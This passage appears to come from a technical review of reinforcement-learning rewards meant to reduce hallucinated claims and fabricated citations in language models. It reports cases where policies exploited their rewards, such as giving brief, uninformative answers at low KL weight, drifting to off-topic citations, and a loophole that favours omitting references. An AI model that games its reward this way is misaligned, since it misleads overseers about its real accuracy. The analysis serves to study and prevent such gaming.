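| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 66.2% | 68.7% |
| Fine-tuning on the most accurate answers | 60.9% | 60.2% | 63.8% | 69.2% |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 58.7% | 68.5% |
| Reward for general quality, from a language model | 65.4% | 58.4% | 68.1% | 67.2% |
| Reward for the share of supported claims | 40.6% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 62.2% |
| Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 37.7% | 41.9% |

The graded reward came close to Binary RAR on Qwen3-8B's long answers but did much worse on short ones. This is probably because the graded reward gives credit for supported claims, and "I don't know" contains none, whereas Binary RAR penalises only answers that the evidence contradicts.

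Binary RAR also preserved the larger model's general quality much better than the graded reward did. Some of the difference may come from how Chen and colleagues ran the experiment. They stopped training if a policy lost more than 10% on any general benchmark, and reported results on the same benchmarks. The graded-reward run also lasted only 1,000 steps, compared with about 2,000 for the others.

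### Shorter answers and refusals

Binary RAR made answers shorter. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct ones hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The policy dropped about 16 claims per biography, nearly all of them false or unsupported. The final grading also counted claims that a search can neither confirm nor refute as errors, so the result suggests that the policy didn't fill its biographies with such claims, although the judge's instructions allow them.

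Refusals were also fairly well targeted. On PopQA, a set of short questions about subjects of varying fame, the trained Qwen3-8B declined to answer 55% of questions. Wrong answers fell from 71% to 27% of the total, while correct ones fell only from about 20% to 18%. If the model had refused as many questions at random, it would have answered only about 10% of all questions correctly. When the prompt required an answer, accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training, so training had not removed the model's knowledge of the facts.

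These results depend on $\beta$, the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. In one experiment with $\beta = 0.001$, the policy exploited the reward by giving brief, uninformative answers. Raising $\beta$ to 0.003 prevented this. The claim in the ICML paper's lay summary that models can't cheat with vaguer or shorter answers is therefore too strong.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, had more trouble with a similar reward. Theirs gave an answer 1 point only if a reference text supported every claim, so an answer with an unconfirmed detail failed just like one with a false detail. They also subtracted up to 0.2 points for answers with little information, and they used no KL penalty.

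That deduction is too small to make detail worthwhile. A sparse answer that is certain to pass earns 0.8 points, while a rich answer earns 1 if every claim passes and 0 otherwise. The rich answer therefore has the higher expected reward only if its chance of passing is above 80%. If each claim has a 95% chance of passing, the rich answer can contain at most four claims.

After training, Qwen3-4B's answers to FActScore questions shrank from 16.6 claims to 8.0, and the share of correct claims rose from 29% to 76%. The share of answers without any error rose from 5% to 44%, but Wang and colleagues counted refusals as error-free, and the trained model refused about 30% of the questions. Refusals may therefore account for most of the 44%.

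They tried two ways to restore detail. A bonus for matching the starting policy's number of claims made answers longer but gave the lowest accuracy of the rewards they compared. A bonus for beating the starting policy's answer on informativeness had little effect on length, possibly because the judge penalised the errors in the starting policy's longer answers.

They also compared the all-or-nothing reward with a graded reward based on the share of supported claims. The graded reward gave slightly better accuracy per claim, which suggests that all-or-nothing scoring isn't always better. Chen and colleagues' better results may come as much from tolerating unconfirmed details and using a KL penalty as from all-or-nothing scoring.

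Refusals can also depend on the prompt. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues gave the policy an instruction in half of the training prompts to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When they left the instruction out of the test prompts, the policy stopped recognising such questions altogether. Developers should therefore measure refusals with the instructions that the finished system will use.

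### Rewarding citations

A reward can also target references directly. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model that searches the web and writes long reports with citations. A language model scores each report against a list of criteria, written for that question with the help of search results. If criterion $k$ has weight $w_k$ and the judge gives it a mark $J_k$ of 0, 0.5 or 1, the score is

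$$S = \frac{\sum_k w_k J_k}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}$$

Criteria for bad behaviour have negative weights. One such criterion penalises copying source text word for word, which raises citation precision because a copied sentence is sure to match its source. Suppose a pulsar report satisfies three criteria, each with a weight of 1, but also copies its sources, which has a weight of −1. Its score is 2/3 instead of 1.

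A separate reward for citations that support relevant claims was active for only the first 650 steps. Shao and colleagues continued one run both with and without this reward and found comparable performance. They conclude that the criteria account for most of the improvement.

Goyal, in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, a student's course project at Stanford, tested a simpler reward for references that exist. A program searches Crossref and OpenAlex, another index of research, and accepts a reference if its title, authors, year and journal match a record closely enough. For an answer with $N$ references, of which $V$ are valid and $I$ invalid, the reward is

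$$R = \frac{V-2I}{N} - 0.1\,\frac{k}{|S|}$$

where $k$ of the answer's $|S|$ sentences have no citation. An answer without references gets −1.

Goyal trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,479 questions about COVID-19 and tested it on 40 other medical questions, with four answers to each. The share of fabricated references fell from 85.5% to a low of 76.7% after 750 steps, then rose to 79.7% with further training. The number of real references rose from 168 to 287, while references per answer barely changed. The gain is statistically clear, but it comes from one training run per setting and one small test.

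Goyal checked for several kinds of gaming, such as repeating the same references across questions, and found none. Before training, the few answers with positive rewards averaged 2.5 references, compared with 7.2 for all answers. At the best point in training, answers with positive rewards averaged 7.5, so the policy wasn't getting higher rewards by citing fewer references.

The reward still has a loophole. Goyal gave answers without references a reward of −1 so that the policy couldn't gain by citing nothing, but the average reward was lower than that both before training (−1.56) and at its best (−1.31). Under this formula, citing references scores better than citing nothing only if at least a third of the references are real. The policy didn't learn to omit references, perhaps because it rarely did so and had few chances to be rewarded for it. A penalty of −2 or lower would be safer.

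The share of references with a DOI, a paper's permanent identifier, fell from 54% to 14%, a change that is harder to interpret. Goyal takes this as a sign of more careful citing. But a DOI that leads to a different paper fails the check, so leaving out the DOI also removes a detail that could expose a fabrication.

### Caps on references and the limits of existence checks

Su, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, trained models to write peer reviews and authors' replies with the help of a search tool. Their reward subtracts one point if any reference is missing from the log of papers the model retrieved. To discourage citation stuffing, it also penalises a ratio of citations to sources above 3.5 and typically limits the reference list to between two and five different works. It subtracts 0.6 points for duplicate references.

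On reviews, the score for references found in the log rose from −0.82 to 0.86. If a clean answer scores 1 and any other −1, the share of clean answers rose from about 9% to 93%. The starting figure probably overstates fabrication, because a real paper that the model remembered but didn't retrieve also fails. People preferred the trained model's reviews to human-written ones 85% of the time, up from 80% for the starting model, so better references apparently made little difference to overall quality.

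A log is a stricter test than a database search because the policy must have retrieved the work. But neither test shows that the work supports the claim. An existence check would accept all of these answers to the pulsar question:

| Answer | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| Vera Rubin discovered the first pulsar, with the correct 1968 paper as the source | The claim is false |
| Bell Burnell discovered it, with the 1968 paper on further pulsars as the source | The paper reports later discoveries |
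| Bell Burnell discovered it, with a famous paper on black holes as the source | The paper is off-topic |
| Bell Burnell discovered it in 1965, with a genuine reference attached to another sentence | The false date has no source |

Goyal observed that, on one specialised question, the trained policy shifted towards citing famous but off-topic papers. A developer therefore has to combine the existence check with a judge that reads the source and compares it with the claim.

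### Adding the policy's own errors

A factuality-aware reward model trained on manufactured errors will meet new kinds of error as the policy changes. One remedy is to update its training data during the run:

1. Sample answers from the current policy to a varied set of prompts.
2. Score them all with the reward model, and have a retrieval-grounded judge check a subset. Half of the subset should be the highest-scoring answers, where overrated errors do most harm. The other half should be random, to estimate accuracy.
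3. Confirm the errors that the judge reports, since many reports can be false alarms when errors are rare.
4. Use each answer with a confirmed error as a rejected response. The chosen response is the same answer with the error corrected or, if no evidence settles the point, with the claim removed.
5. Retrain the reward model on the new pairs together with the old ones, then continue training the policy.

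For example, the policy might keep giving the same wrong birth year for Robin Collins, and the reward model might score it above the true one. The new pair then favours the answer with the true year over the one with the wrong year. If the policy's answers have instead become vague, the reward model needs training on more pairs that favour complete answers.

Researchers have tested some parts of this procedure, but mostly in other settings:

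| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Training on the current policy's answers | Worked better than DPO on pairs collected once, both for Chen and colleagues and in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* |
| Checking answers by retrieval during training | Both projects did this, but for every answer instead of a subset |
| Updating the reward as the policy changes | Shao and colleagues kept adding criteria based on the policy's latest answers. Leaving this out lowered average performance by up to 2 points, and the gap grew during training |
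| Retraining a reward model on errors that it overrated | None of these projects tested this |
| Stopping when general ability falls | Chen and colleagues used a limit of 10% |

Earlier evidence on the untested step is mixed. Kang and colleagues' reward model worked better when its training answers resembled the policy's. But Goyal and Durrett found that adding 200 examples from the summariser they were testing made little difference to a detector already trained on output from similar systems.

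While the policy trains, the developer should track its claims per answer, refusals, citations and accuracy on a separate set of prompts. A different judge, preferably with different sources, should measure accuracy, and people should check some of its verdicts. If the reward keeps rising while this accuracy stays flat, the policy is probably exploiting the reward.
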